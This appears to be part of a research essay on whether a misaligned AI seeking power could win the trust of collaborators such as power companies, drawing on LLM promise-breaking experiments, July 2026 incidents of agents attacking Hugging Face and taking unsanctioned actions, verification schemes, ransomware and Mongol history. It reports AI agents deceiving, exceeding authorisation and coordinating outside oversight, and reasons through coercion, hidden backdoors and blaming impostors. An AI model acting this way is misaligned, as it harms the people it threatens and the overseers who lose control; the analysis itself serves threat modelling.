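The experiments closest to the power companies' problem use games in which models announce a move and then choose one. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five copies of the same model play six games of ten rounds each. In each round, every copy wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others, and then made its real move. In one game, the Diner's Dilemma, the five players split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to announce a cheap dish and order an expensive one.

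How often the models broke their announcements depended heavily on the game:

| Model | Game with few broken announcements | Game with many |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |

In the Weakest Link, the group's reward depends on the member who works least, so players want to match one another. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, someone has to accept a loss or everyone suffers, and each player would rather someone else did. Claude Opus 4.6 kept its word in all 1,000 moves in the first game but broke it in more than half of its moves in the second.

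The rates also changed as the copies learned what the others were doing, so the first few moves of Claude and GPT-5.2 were a poor guide to their later conduct. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude broke every announcement in the first round, 6 per cent in the second, and between 12 and 28 per cent after that. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 10 per cent in the first round to more than 33 per cent by the fifth.

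These figures are a poor estimate of how often an AI would betray collaborators, because the models lost nothing by making an announcement and each was told to maximise its own outcome. Breaking an announcement was also not always harmful. In the Diner's Dilemma, copies of Llama usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left everybody better off. But the large differences between games suggest that an AI's record in one kind of situation may not predict its conduct in another.

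A companion paper, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested nine models in one-off versions of the same games. The models broke their announcements in 56.6 per cent of scenarios on average. The researchers had assigned those announcements, so the models were not breaking promises they had chosen to make.

The researchers also asked each model five times per scenario and counted only the most common answer. This makes models easier to compare, but it can hide differences between copies. If 30 per cent of a model's copies would break their word in a game with two options, a majority of five copies would do so only about 16 per cent of the time. A company dealing with a single copy would still face a 30 per cent risk.

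An AI might also run on several different models. When Shi and colleagues mixed models in the repeated Diner's Dilemma, Llama acted as if announcements were binding, while Claude and GPT-5.2 did not. A lone Llama announcing first among four Claudes earned 0.02 per round, while each Claude earned 2.62. If the AI used both kinds of model, some of its agents might treat a promise to a power company as binding while others gave it little weight.

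### Two incidents in July 2026

Two incidents outside these games also show copies of one model acting differently. Both concern whether agents did things nobody had authorised, rather than whether AIs keep promises.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that some 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them (58 per cent) took part in the attack. About 95 per cent of the attackers, and about 90 per cent of all the agents on the board, were copies of one internal model. Most of the agents that did not take part therefore had the same weights as most of the attackers.

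Much of this difference seems to depend on when each agent was running. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing joined in. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never used the board. So whether a copy took part depended largely on what it happened to come across.

A few agents did respond differently to the same opportunity. Wijk and colleagues found one that recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part, and another that held back from some of it. The investigators may have missed others, because they relied on AI systems to search a huge volume of records and could check only some of the results by hand.

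The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found less uniform behaviour in its own security tests that month. According to AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35, and the other five models in none of their combined 44.

In about a third of random pairs of Mythos 5 runs, only one run included an unsanctioned action. Some of this variation came from the instructions, because AISI had misconfigured the task in a number of runs so that it seemed impossible to solve within the rules. The runs were not independent. Later agents reused what an earlier one had left behind, so the 19 actions amount to a few connected episodes. AISI had also switched off some of the usual safeguards, and it warns that it cannot say how likely such behaviour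 is elsewhere.

### What a clean record can rule out

If each copy independently breaks its word 1 per cent of the time, the chance that 300 public cases are all clean is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. If the rate is 0.1 per cent, the chance is about 74 per cent. A clean record of 300 cases is therefore good evidence against the higher rate but does little to rule out the lower one.

Observing 300 cases without a betrayal rules out only betrayal rates above about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Among a million collaborators, a rate of 1 per cent would mean 10,000 betrayals. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 cases without a betrayal, and lowering it to one in a million would take about 3 million.

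A company that cared only about its own safety might accept a 1 per cent risk, since it would submit even if *p* were far below 99 per cent. But it might be exposed to many copies at once. If 100 copies could each wreck its grid, and each independently broke its word 1 per cent of the time, the chance that all of them kept it would be about 37 per cent, which is the lower benchmark. With 300 copies, it would be 5 per cent. The AI could reduce this risk by giving only a few copies access to the grid, or by requiring several to agree before any of them acted.

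Scattered failures would also damage the AI's reputation out of proportion to their rate. Ten thousand betrayals would produce many news stories, and most readers would not know how many collaborators the AI had spared.

Failures might also cluster by version. Suppose one in ten versions of the AI has a flaw that makes it betray collaborators, and the 300 clean cases all come from three versions. The chance that all three lack the flaw is 0.9³, or 73 per cent, and the next version still has a one in ten chance of having it. The 300 cases amount to three tests, for much the same reason that simultaneous precedents add little.

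The statistical limits also apply only to situations like those in the record. Claude Opus 4.6 kept all 1,000 of its announcements in the Weakest Link, which would normally rule out a failure rate above 0.3 per cent. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, its failure rate was about 60 per cent.

All of this arithmetic fails if the copies coordinate their betrayals. Copies with orders to turn on everyone once the last power company gives in would, like the opportunist described earlier, have a clean record until that day, whether the record covered 300 cases or 3 million. Independent failures at a rate of 1 per cent would leave 990,000 of a million collaborators unharmed, but a coordinated betrayal could harm all of them.

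### Names that others can borrow and the AI can drop

Anyone can sign a letter with the AI's name. A human gang might do so to frighten a company into paying, then attack it anyway. Suppose half of the letters in the AI's name come from impostors who never keep their word, and the AI spares 90 per cent of those who submit. A company that cannot tell the letters apart should put its chance of being spared if it submits at 45 per cent, which is above the lower benchmark but below the upper one. Ransomware gangs whose affiliates share a brand have a similar problem.

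The impostors would do much less damage to the threat. A company that refuses an impostor and then loses its grid learns that refusing a letter with the AI's name on it is dangerous, even if the company is wrong about who sent it.

The AI could also exploit the confusion by blaming a betrayal on an impostor, a faulty copy, or a different system. It would never acquire a bad record if the audience accepted every such excuse, but it would be blamed for things it had not done if the audience accepted none.

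Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied a version of this problem in 2001, in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. When people online can change their names for free, those with bad records start again, so an honest newcomer looks the same as a cheat with a fresh name. A community can still sustain cooperation by making newcomers "pay their dues", which means accepting worse treatment until they have built a record. Newcomers must lose at least as much from this treatment as a cheat would gain, or cheating and starting again would still be profitable. Honest newcomers suffer under this rule, but Friedman and Resnick showed that no other arrangement does much better while names are free. They proposed that a trusted intermediary give each person one identifier that they could not replace.

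*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) applies the problem to AI agents that sell services. In the model, an agent's reputation depends on how good its record is and how much evidence supports that record. A better reputation brings in more business, so customers entrust more to the agent at any moment. The agent can keep working honestly, or it can take part of what they have entrusted to it and restart from a worse position, under a new name or its damaged old one. A better reputation therefore gives the agent both more to gain and more to lose by cheating.

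Whether an agent gains by cheating can depend on how quickly it can rebuild trust under a new name. Suppose its current name will bring it future business worth 100, cheating now would gain it 30, and restarting under a new name would cost 10. If it can rebuild quickly, so that its business after restarting is worth 90, cheating yields 30 + 90 − 10 = 110, which is more than the 100 it would get by staying honest. If rebuilding is slow and that business is worth only 50, cheating yields 70, so the agent stays honest. An audience can therefore discourage cheating by being slow to trust new names, even when those names are free.

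This helps the power companies more than it helps smaller collaborators. The AI runs in data centres that the companies supply, so it could not easily pass itself off to them as somebody else. But if it reached contractors and individual employees only online, it could use a hundred names and keep the one with the best record. Copies of the AI could also pose as grateful collaborators and vouch for it. Gatta and colleagues note that one owner of many identities could use them to vouch for one another, but they leave this out of their model.

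Another option is to make agents put down a deposit that they lose if they cheat. The AI could leave money with a third party, but the deposit would restrain it only if it could not take the money back after winning.

### What checks can establish

Digital signatures can guard against some impostors. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent accidentally posted in another's name, and a different agent worried that somebody might do this on purpose. At least 19 agents then published keys and sent 429 signed messages. As Wijk and colleagues explain, a signature showed that a message came from whoever had first claimed that name, but nothing confirmed that the original claim was genuine. At least one agent also seems to have acted on a signature without checking it.

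If the AI signed its letters, the companies could likewise tell that this week's letter was signed with the same key as last week's, but not which copy had used the key or whether that copy's weights or instructions had changed in the meantime.

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes a certificate that records an agent's model and tools and becomes invalid if either changes. A verifier can then test whether the declared model really ran by giving it the recorded inputs again and comparing the answers. Models do not always give the same answer to the same input, which makes this test harder. Zhou compared nine models and found a 5.8-fold difference in how consistently they repeated their answers.

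Zhou also derives a limit on what these replays can show. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, an agent that passes 300 checks could still differ from the declared model about 1 per cent of the time. The calculation is the same as for 300 clean precedents, so the checks have the same weakness, which is that an agent that ran the declared model whenever it expected a check would pass all of them.

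Replaying inputs also requires access to the model, so the companies would need help from the AI itself or from its developer, if the developer still had the same weights. In Zhou's scheme, trust starts with people or organisations that issue certificates, and the security proofs assume that no attacker controls them. An AI that had escaped its developer's control would have to vouch for itself. Zhou also proves that one unverifiable agent breaks the check for every agent after it in the chain. If the AI passed its orders through an unknown system, the companies could not trace what happened after that point.

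Outsiders can sometimes test whether a service is running a different system from the one it names by comparing its answers with those of a reference copy. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin used this method in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) and found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers measurably different from those of the weights Meta had published. The method requires a trusted reference copy, which the public might not have for an AI trying to take power.

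None of these checks would show what the AI will do later. Even a perfect check would only confirm which model the companies are dealing with, and that model might be disposed to betray collaborators after it wins.

The companies would also need to know that the record was complete. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, point out that signatures show a log's entries are genuine but do not stop its operator from deleting others. An AI that spared 300 collaborators and harmed 100 could publish genuine, signed records of only the 300 it spared. They propose anchoring the log in a blockchain, which no single participant can alter. This would protect existing entries, but a collaborator whom the AI had harmed might never get the chance to make one.

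Chishti and colleagues would also keep a separate record for each type of work. In their example, an agent that has completed 500 debugging jobs with a 92 per cent success rate gets no credit for them when it applies to do a security audit. They have not tested the system, but the principle seems sound for the power companies too. An AI might reliably spare contractors, who pose no danger to it, but not a company that could cut off its electricity.

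### Who pays when one copy betrays someone

When outsiders cannot fully check an individual's record, they judge that individual partly by its group, an idea Jean Tirole developed in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996). The same group can settle into either of two patterns. If outsiders trust the group, a member has something to lose from being caught cheating, so most members behave well and the trust continues. If outsiders distrust the group, honesty gains a member little, so more members cheat and confirm the distrust.

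Tirole showed that a temporary burst of cheating can leave a previously honest group dishonest and distrusted for a long time. The members who cheated gain little by reforming because their records are already stained, so they continue to cheat. Newcomers look much like these members to outsiders, who therefore distrust the newcomers too. This gives the newcomers little reason to be honest, and by the time the original cheats have left, the newcomers have stained records of their own.

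The public might treat all AI systems as one such group, as the participants in Jiang and colleagues' trust game did with bots. An AI that had harmed nobody could then face distrust because of what other models did in July 2026. It could also gain unearned trust if people had spent years using helpful AI assistants and assumed it was similar.

Sharing a reputation can also tempt individual members to exploit it. Suppose one of 50 copies gains 5 units by betraying a collaborator, and every copy, including the betrayer, loses 2 units because people trust them less. The betrayer comes out 3 ahead while the group loses 95 overall, so a copy would betray the collaborator if it cared only about its own results, but not if it cared about the whole group. Tirole's theory is about people with separate interests, so it applies to an AI only to the extent that its copies put their own tasks first.

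The agents in the Hugging Face incident put the group first surprisingly often. Many risked failing their own tasks to find out something useful to the others, and Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of agents taking advantage of others' work. One agent promised to make such a sacrifice and then tried to put it off, but apparently kept its promise after another agent urged it to. But a third agent abandoned a risky experiment just before finishing because the experiment might have spoiled that agent's own result. These agents were helping one another, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how they would treat promises to people.

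### Could copies be more uniform than an army?

An AI's copies might still behave more alike than the members of any human force. Soldiers have their own fears, grudges and desire for plunder, and officers cannot watch all of them. At Fort William Henry, the French commander granted terms that his allies then broke. An AI could give every copy the same weights and standing order, and replace any copy that disobeyed. It could also require one central copy to approve every attack on a collaborator.

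The Hugging Face incident gives this idea some support. Over 90 per cent of the agents that were active at the right time joined the attack, although no human had organised them and their developer had meant to keep them apart. They also invented rules for pausing and vetoing one another's plans. In one case, an agent asked permission to contact an outsider, another vetoed it as unethical, and the first agent complied. In another, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and went ahead when none did. An AI that had designed its chain of command in advance could probably coordinate better than agents that made one up in a few days.

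If the companies believed that the copies were this uniform, the AI could build its reputation faster, because it would not need a separate record for each copy. In the example at the start of this section, *c* would be close to 1, so one company could learn a good deal from how a different copy had treated a neighbouring company. But the AI could no longer plausibly blame a betrayal on one faulty copy, and the companies would learn as much about all the copies from a single betrayal as they had from a single act of sparing.

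Uniformity would also make it easier for the copies to turn on their collaborators all at once. An army that has spent months sparing prisoners may contain officers who would refuse an order to kill them, and a commander who expects refusals may never give that order. An AI whose copies all obeyed the same instruction would face no such refusals. Some disagreement among the copies might therefore be the companies' best protection against a sudden betrayal, but it would also make the AI's day-to-day promises less reliable.

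The AI would still have to convince the companies that its copies would all treat collaborators the same way, because the companies could not see its standing orders. Even if it published them, it might be keeping others secret. Better evidence would be that copies with different jobs, in different regions, all spared collaborators even when the local copy would have gained by harming them. Collecting such cases would take longer than copying the weights to another machine.

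## Pirates and ransomware gangs with a reputation for keeping their word

Pirates and ransomware gangs have faced the AI's problem on a smaller scale. No court would enforce their promises, and their victims had good reason to think them dishonest. Both still needed victims to believe that resisting would bring harm and that giving in would prevent it, and many victims did believe this.

### Quarter for ships that surrendered

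Pirates usually outgunned the merchant ships they attacked, but a fight could still kill some of them, damage their ship or sink the cargo. Leeson (2010), in *Pirational choice*, used trial records, newspapers and governors' letters to study how pirate crews in the Atlantic and Caribbean, mostly between 1716 and 1726, avoided such fights. The pirates promised to kill everyone on a ship that resisted and spare everyone on one that surrendered.

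Pirates gained nothing immediate from killing a defeated crew, and desperate sailors might injure some of them. The killing was worthwhile only because later crews would hear of it. A promise of mercy was easier to keep, because killing people who had surrendered was also risky and would have encouraged the next crew to fight. Captain Edward Low's men mutilated sailors who had merely shown signs of defending their ship. Other captains gave goods, or even a vessel, to crews that had cooperated.

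Pirates released many of their captives, who told other sailors what had happened, and newspapers printed their stories. In June 1718 the *Boston News-Letter* reported that pirates had butchered crews that resisted, and that sailors were now refusing to fight. That month it also reported that Captain William Wyer's crew had told him they would fight Spaniards but not pirates. When the attackers turned out to be Blackbeard's men, the crew abandoned the ship. In 1721 the British government passed a law to make armed merchant ships resist, but the law had little success.

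The 1718 reports came about two years into this wave of piracy, but sailors had grown up with stories of earlier buccaneers, so the reputation probably took longer than two years to form. Leeson calls his account "unavoidably conjectural", since few pirates left any explanation of what they did. Newspapers also heard mainly from survivors. If pirates killed a whole crew after it surrendered, nobody was left to report it, and the ship's owners might have blamed a storm.

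The pirates' promise was unusually easy to check because it had to hold for only a few hours or days. Once the pirates sailed away, their captives knew they were safe, and most would never meet that crew again. A power company that submits to the AI can never know it is safe in this way, because the AI could still break its promise later.

### Why a gang gives the files back

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that only the attacker's key can unlock them, and the gang behind it demands payment for the key, usually in cryptocurrency. These gangs resemble the AI more than pirates do, because they attack from a distance and their victims know them only by a brand name. The victim cannot reverse the payment, so a gang that has been paid could save itself trouble by ignoring the victim.

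In *Ransomware and Reputation*, Cartwright and Cartwright (2019) worked out when a gang should restore the files after it has been paid. In each round of their model, the gang attacks a new victim and demands a ransom *r*. The victim values her files at *v* and thinks she will get them back with probability *β* if she pays, so she pays when *r* < *βv*. Restoring the files costs the gang *c*, because it has to match the payment to the victim and help her use the key.

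If victims cannot tell one gang from another, a single gang's conduct has almost no effect on *β*, and the gang should never restore any files. If instead one broken promise would stop every later victim from paying, the gang should restore the files as long as

*δ* > *c* / [*q*(*r* − *c*) + *c*],

where *q* is the share of victims who pay and *δ* is the value the gang puts on income from the next victim, compared with the same income today.

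Suppose victims' files are worth anything from nothing to $100,000, with every value equally likely, and restoring them costs the gang $1,000. A gang that everyone trusts earns most by demanding $50,500, which just under half of its victims will pay. Breaking its word saves it $1,000 but costs it about $24,500 in expected profit on each later victim. It should therefore restore the files if it sees even a 5 per cent chance of one more attack. (The formula requires *δ* to exceed about 0.04 here. Cartwright and Cartwright give 0.02 for the same case, because their worked version leaves out *q*.)

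Real victims would probably look at several earlier cases and might forgive one failure. Cartwright and Cartwright therefore also let each victim set *β* equal to the share of the last *n* payers who recovered their files. When *n* is large, cheating one victim barely lowers that share, so a gang that is at all impatient can gain by cheating occasionally, much like the seller with a long record in Pei's model. If the gang in the example values each round 10 per cent less than the one before, cheating once is sure to be profitable when victims look back over more than about 455 payers.

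They also simulated gangs that each attacked 1,000 victims. A fully patient gang earned more the more often it restored files. When restoring files cost ten times as much and each round was worth 10 per cent less than the last, the gang did best by never restoring anything, unless victims considered only how it had treated the last two payers. It could collect ransoms from people who had not yet learned that it didn't restore files. An AI that expected to win within days would have the same incentive to cheat people, and it could gain more by doing so if they learned slowly.

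### How soon victims began to pay

Cartwright and Cartwright name CryptoLocker as a brand with a good reputation for restoring files. It appeared in September 2013, and that November the police department in Swansea, Massachusetts, paid the gang about $750 and recovered its files. An international police operation had shut CryptoLocker down by June 2014, so the gang had at most nine months to earn its reputation.

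WannaCry got a bad reputation much faster. It spread around the world on 12 May 2017, and within days security researchers were warning victims not to pay, because its operators had no reliable way to tell who had paid.

A new ransomware brand can also attract a large payment within a year. DarkSide appeared in August 2020. In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast, paid it about $4.4 million the day after discovering the attack. This is weak evidence that Colonial trusted DarkSide. Colonial had shut down its pipeline and stood to lose far more than the ransom, so it might have paid even if it thought the gang would probably cheat it.

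How often gangs restored files after payment is less clear. In a 2018 survey that Cartwright and Cartwright cite, about half of the victims who paid recovered their data. They point out that some gangs might always restore files while others never do, or that individual gangs might do so only some of the time. If half of all gangs always restore files and the rest never do, one confirmed recovery raises the next victim's *β* for that gang from 50 to 100 per cent. If every gang restores files half the time, *β* stays at 50 per cent, however well known the gang is.

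Victims have become much less willing to pay. Coveware, a company that negotiates with gangs on victims' behalf, reported that about 85 per cent of its cases ended in payment in early 2019 and 23 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. When the gang had stolen data without encrypting anything, the figure for that quarter was 19 per cent. Coveware's clients may not be typical, and better backups probably explain much of the fall.

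Official figures exist for one large gang, LockBit, whose systems the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) took over in February 2024. LockBit rented its software to freelance hackers, known as affiliates, who carried out the attacks. According to the NCA's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, affiliates built more than 7,000 attacks in about 20 months, and at least 2,110 victims negotiated to some degree. Up to 114 of the 194 affiliates seem never to have received a ransom. These figures do not give a payment rate, but they suggest that even the best-known gang often failed to get paid.

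### Paying for deletion

Many ransomware gangs now copy a victim's data before encrypting it, then demand payment both for the decryption key and for deleting the copy. The victim can test the key as soon as it arrives, but can't tell whether the gang kept a copy unless the data leaks.

Suppose a company thinks a gang is equally likely to delete or keep stolen data, and that kept data has a 5 per cent chance of leaking within a year. If 20 earlier payers have each gone a year without a leak, the company's belief that the gang deletes data rises only to about 74 per cent. By contrast, one working decryption key rules out the possibility that the gang never sends any.

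A gang can also sell stolen data to somebody else, so deleting it means giving up a possible second income. *Game Theory of Data-selling Ransomware* concludes that attackers who can sell stolen data, unlike those using older forms of ransomware, don't need to keep their reputation as high as possible.

LockBit typically argued in its ransom notes that "nobody will pay us in the future" if it failed to supply keys or delete data after payment (quoted by the cybercrime news site Krebs on Security, 2024). This is roughly the argument of the Cartwrights' model when applied to keys, but it fails for deletion because future victims would not find out if the gang kept the data.

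Victims who had paid LockBit did not learn that it had kept their data until police seized its systems, four years into its operation. According to the National Crime Agency's *Operation Cronos*, the group accounted for a quarter of ransomware attacks in its last year before the takeover. The agency's *International investigation disrupts the world's most harmful cyber crime group* announced the discovery of paying victims' data on 20 February 2024. In May the agency added that LockBit "did not routinely delete" data after payment. SecurityWeek reports that US charges against the group's leader, Dmitry Khoroshev, contain the same allegation.

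The seized records also contradicted LockBit's claims about its own discipline. After an affiliate attacked a children's hospital in December 2022, the gang apologised, said it had given the hospital a free key, and announced that it had expelled the attacker. Nobody outside the gang could check the expulsion, though the hospital could test the key. The National Crime Agency found that the attacker had stayed on, built 127 attacks and negotiated with 50 victims. It also found many cases in which victims paid for keys that did not work and got no help from LockBit, though these victims learned quickly that the gang had cheated them.

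By May 2024 LockBit's active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69, and its monthly attacks in the UK were down by 73 per cent. The loss of reputation cannot explain the whole decline, because the police had also seized the gang's servers, source code and more than 1,000 keys, and had two people arrested.

LockBit then struggled to make even its threats believable. It padded its new website with old victims and took credit for attacks that used other gangs' software. It threatened to publish data from Fulton County, Georgia, on 29 February unless the county paid. The county did not pay, and LockBit removed the entry from its site. Experts told Krebs on Security that the gang had probably lost the data in the police raid and was bluffing. A version called LockBit 4.0 later appeared, so the brand survived in some form.

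Companies that paid LockBit may not have avoided publicity either. Computer Weekly's *Streisand effect* describes an early analysis by Max Smeets, who had supervised access to the seized data. He compared press coverage of 100 companies that paid with coverage of 100 that refused, and found that those that paid were more likely to appear in the news. A severe attack may both push a company to pay and attract reporters, so the payment may not have caused the coverage. Still, the finding suggests that companies that give in cannot count on keeping it quiet, so an AI might gain more known precedents than its collaborators would like.

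### How ALPHV treated its partner

ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, was another gang that relied on affiliates, promising each of them between 60 and 90 per cent of any ransom. In December 2023 the FBI and its partners seized the gang's website and released a tool for unlocking victims' files. The gang re-formed and raised its top commission to 90 per cent, presumably because affiliates now needed a better offer to stay.

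In February 2024 an affiliate of the ransomware gang ALPHV, calling himself Notchy, broke into Change Healthcare, which processes nearly 40 per cent of US medical claims. On 1 March somebody sent about $22 million to a cryptocurrency address that researchers had already linked to ALPHV. Two days later Notchy complained on a criminal forum that the gang had kept all the money and suspended his account, and said he still had the stolen data.

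A representative of the gang replied that it was closing and blamed the police. Its website displayed an FBI seizure notice, but researchers found that it had been copied from the genuine December notice. The US Justice Department, Europol and the NCA told The Record that they had nothing to do with it. In Insurance Journal (2024), the researcher Will Thomas called the closure "a classic exit scam", in which a gang fakes its downfall, keeps its partners' money and starts again under a new name. He added that researchers already believed ALPHV was DarkSide, the gang that Colonial had paid, under a new name.

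The Cartwrights' model helps to explain the timing. At the advertised rates, the gang owed Notchy between $13.2 million and $19.8 million. The police had shown by December that they could get into its systems, so it had reason to doubt how much more it would earn as ALPHV. The gang could have been making the same calculation all along, honouring many smaller debts while its future business was worth more than they were, and cheating when one debt exceeded the value of that business. The complaint comes only from Notchy, a criminal, but the recorded payment and the copied notice support it.

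Infosecurity Magazine's *Change Healthcare Hit By Cyber Extortion Again* reports that about a month after Change Healthcare paid the ransom, a new gang called RansomHub threatened to release the stolen data. RansomHub claimed that it had the data and ALPHV did not, according to *Data allegedly from Change Healthcare ransomware attack raises more questions than answers*, and gave samples to *WIRED*, which found them credible. Change Healthcare saw no sign of a second break-in, so the data had probably come from the first.

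Andrew Witty, chief executive of Change's parent company, UnitedHealth, confirmed to Congress that UnitedHealth had paid $22 million in Bitcoin. He had paid to protect patients' data, according to Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Hack Put Data of One in Three Americans at Risk*. When asked whether he could say that the hackers had kept no copies, he answered, "I cannot affirmatively say that" (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *What We Learned*). The company also had to rebuild much of its computer infrastructure from scratch.

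A person who helps the AI would be in a position more like Notchy's than Change Healthcare's. By the time Notchy's payment was due, the gang had no further use for him because he had already done what it needed. Other criminals heard about the betrayal within days, but by then the gang was leaving.

### Which promises an AI could prove quickly

The ransomware cases suggest that an AI could build trust faster by making promises that people can test at once. It could lock a power company's control systems, rather than only threaten the grid, and release them when the company agreed to keep the power on. Engineers would know within hours whether the systems worked. After a few cases like this, other companies might reasonably believe that giving in ends an attack.

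The engineers would have much less reason to believe that the AI would leave them alone afterwards. It could keep a hidden way back into the control systems, just as LockBit kept copies of data, and the engineers might never find it.

Gangs also keep their promises because they want future victims to pay. An AI with its own electricity supply would not have that reason to keep its word to the power companies, so ALPHV's conduct towards Notchy would be a better guide to its behavior than the many times gangs handed over working keys.

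A ransomware victim also has less at stake than someone deciding whether to collaborate with a misaligned AI. If a gang takes the ransom and sends no key, the company loses more money but can usually carry on. People who feared for their lives, or who would be giving an AI permanent power over them, could not expect to recover from a broken promise.

Ransomware victims also have help judging a gang's record. A negotiator who handles hundreds of cases learns which brands supply working keys, and an insurer can learn the same from its claims, including cases that its clients never make public. An insurer can even accept paying a fairly unreliable gang, because savings on some clients offset losses on others. This does not always lead to more payments. *How Cyber Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision* (Cartwright, Cartwright and MacColl, 2023) drew on interviews with 65 professionals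 and found them divided on whether insured victims were more likely to pay.

The power companies could pool their records in a similar way, and the same insurers and security firms might do it for them. Companies would then trust an honest AI sooner, since each would hear about cases that others had kept quiet. Pooling records would also expose a broken promise sooner, if anyone could tell it had been broken. LockBit's victims had negotiators and insurers too, but it took a police raid to show that the gang had kept their data.

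## What conquerors' records show and where the comparison fails

Unlike ransomware gangs, conquerors went on to rule the people they had spared. Their records can show how collaborators fared years after submitting, which is what people would most need to know about the AI. The Mongols are the usual example. In the familiar account, Genghis Khan spared cities that submitted and destroyed those that resisted, and later cities surrendered with little resistance because they had heard what happened to both.

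In the Lieber Institute's *Laws of Yesterday's Wars Symposium*, Samuel White writes that Mongol law required commanders to promise to spare people who submitted voluntarily, and that a "great principle" required them to keep their word. He cites Möngke Khan's instructions to his brother Hülegü in the 1250s to treat the obedient kindly and humiliate anyone who resisted. But those instructions don't show whether Möngke's commanders followed them.

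In *A Programme of Terror and Cruelty*, Gießauf argues from European accounts of the 1240s that the Mongols used terror deliberately. They called a city that refused to surrender a *mo balyq*, or "bad city", and killed its citizens outside the walls as a warning to others. Gießauf quotes the historian David Morgan, who compared this reasoning with President Truman's over Hiroshima and Nagasaki and wrote that "there can be no disputing that it worked".

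### Six cities, 1219–1222

The Mongol invasion of the Khwarazmian Empire, which covered much of Iran and Central Asia, is a good test because many cities had to choose in quick succession. It began after the governor of Otrar killed a caravan of merchants sent by Genghis Khan, and the empire's ruler, Shah Muhammad, executed at least one of the envoys who came to demand compensation. Jackson (2017), in *The Mongols and the Islamic World*, pieced together the fate of each city from chronicles that often disagree. With dates from other histories, the sequence was roughly this:

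| City | What the city did | What the Mongols did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otrar, late 1219 to early 1220 | Held out for months | Executed the governor; one chronicler says they killed everyone, but some men from Otrar later served in Mongol sieges | Bukhara surrendered, perhaps before Otrar fell |
| Bukhara, early 1220 | Surrendered after its troops fled, but the citadel fought on | Killed the garrison; spared most citizens, but robbed and deported them | Samarkand's citizens attacked the besiegers, then surrendered |
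| Samarkand, March 1220 | Surrendered within days, but the citadel fought on | Treated citizens as at Bukhara; killed soldiers who had surrendered | Balkh, Sarakhs and Nishapur submitted; Gurganj fought |
| Merv, early 1221 | Surrendered after about a week, on a promise of fair treatment | Killed almost everyone except craftsmen | Nishapur offered to surrender |
| Nishapur, April 1221 | Had submitted in 1220, then rebelled and killed a Mongol general | Refused the new offer and killed almost everyone except 400 craftsmen | Herat fought for eight to ten days, then surrendered |
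| Herat, 1221 to June 1222 | Surrendered on terms, then rebelled | Killed the garrison but spared most citizens; after the revolt, killed almost everyone | The campaign was nearly over |

Even the cities that the Mongols spared suffered terribly. A Persian chronicle excerpted in *Ways of the World with Sources* describes how they killed more than 30,000 of Bukhara's Turkic defenders, sold their wives and children into slavery, and conscripted the city's young men for the attack on Samarkand. The Mongols drove such conscripts ahead of their own troops and made them fill in moats under fire, so a young man who survived Bukhara's surrender might still have died attacking another city.

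Still, towns that submitted promptly usually escaped a massacre. Juvaini writes in *The History of the World-Conqueror* that Genghis Khan, on the road to Samarkand, left villages alone if they submitted and besieged those that fought. Jackson finds the same pattern in most places where enough evidence survives. At Jand, the Mongols executed only some leaders who had insulted their envoy, and Tabriz twice paid them to go away. But Jackson also lists nine towns whose destruction he cannot explain, often because no surviving record shows whether they resisted.

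Merv surrendered and the Mongols massacred its people anyway. According to a chronicle translated in *Indian Antiquary Vol 13*, they had offered to make the city's commander its governor and then withdraw. Jackson's explanation is that Genghis Khan's son Tolui, who took Merv, may have seen it as a rebel city that deserved no mercy. Some of its leaders had earlier offered to submit, but a rival faction seized the city, killed one of them and helped Sarakhs to rebel. People in a distant city who heard only about the promise and the massacre would have concluded that the Mongols broke their word.

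Yet Herat accepted Tolui's promise a few months later, and he kept it for everyone but the garrison. Herat's people may not have known what he had promised Merv, or they may have thought a doubtful promise was better than almost certain death if he took the city by force.

Later in 1221, Shah Muhammad's son Jalal al-Din defeated a Mongol army near Parwan, in what is now Afghanistan. The victory gave several cities that had submitted, including Balkh and Herat, hope that resistance could succeed, and they rebelled. They did so despite having good reason to expect harsh punishment, since only months earlier the Mongols had destroyed Nishapur for rebelling.

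The submission formula from earlier shows how much one battle could matter. Suppose a city gives resistance a 10 per cent chance of success and is 90 per cent sure that the Mongols will punish it if it resists and loses. It submits if it sees more than a 19 per cent chance that they will spare it if it submits. If news of a Mongol defeat raises resistance's chance of success to 50 per cent, the threshold rises to 55 per cent. Likewise, if one company cut off an AI's power and came to no harm, the AI could lose its hold over companies that had believed both its threat and its assurance.

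### What the terror added to the army

Many of these cities might have surrendered to so strong an army even if they had known nothing about its past conduct. Shah Muhammad had split his troops among the cities instead of facing the Mongols in the field, and then fled. Bukhara's citizens asked for terms only after their soldiers deserted them. The shah's empire was also new and divided. Jackson quotes a governor who refused to join a Turkic general against the Mongols: "We are Ghūrīs and you are Turks; we cannot live together."

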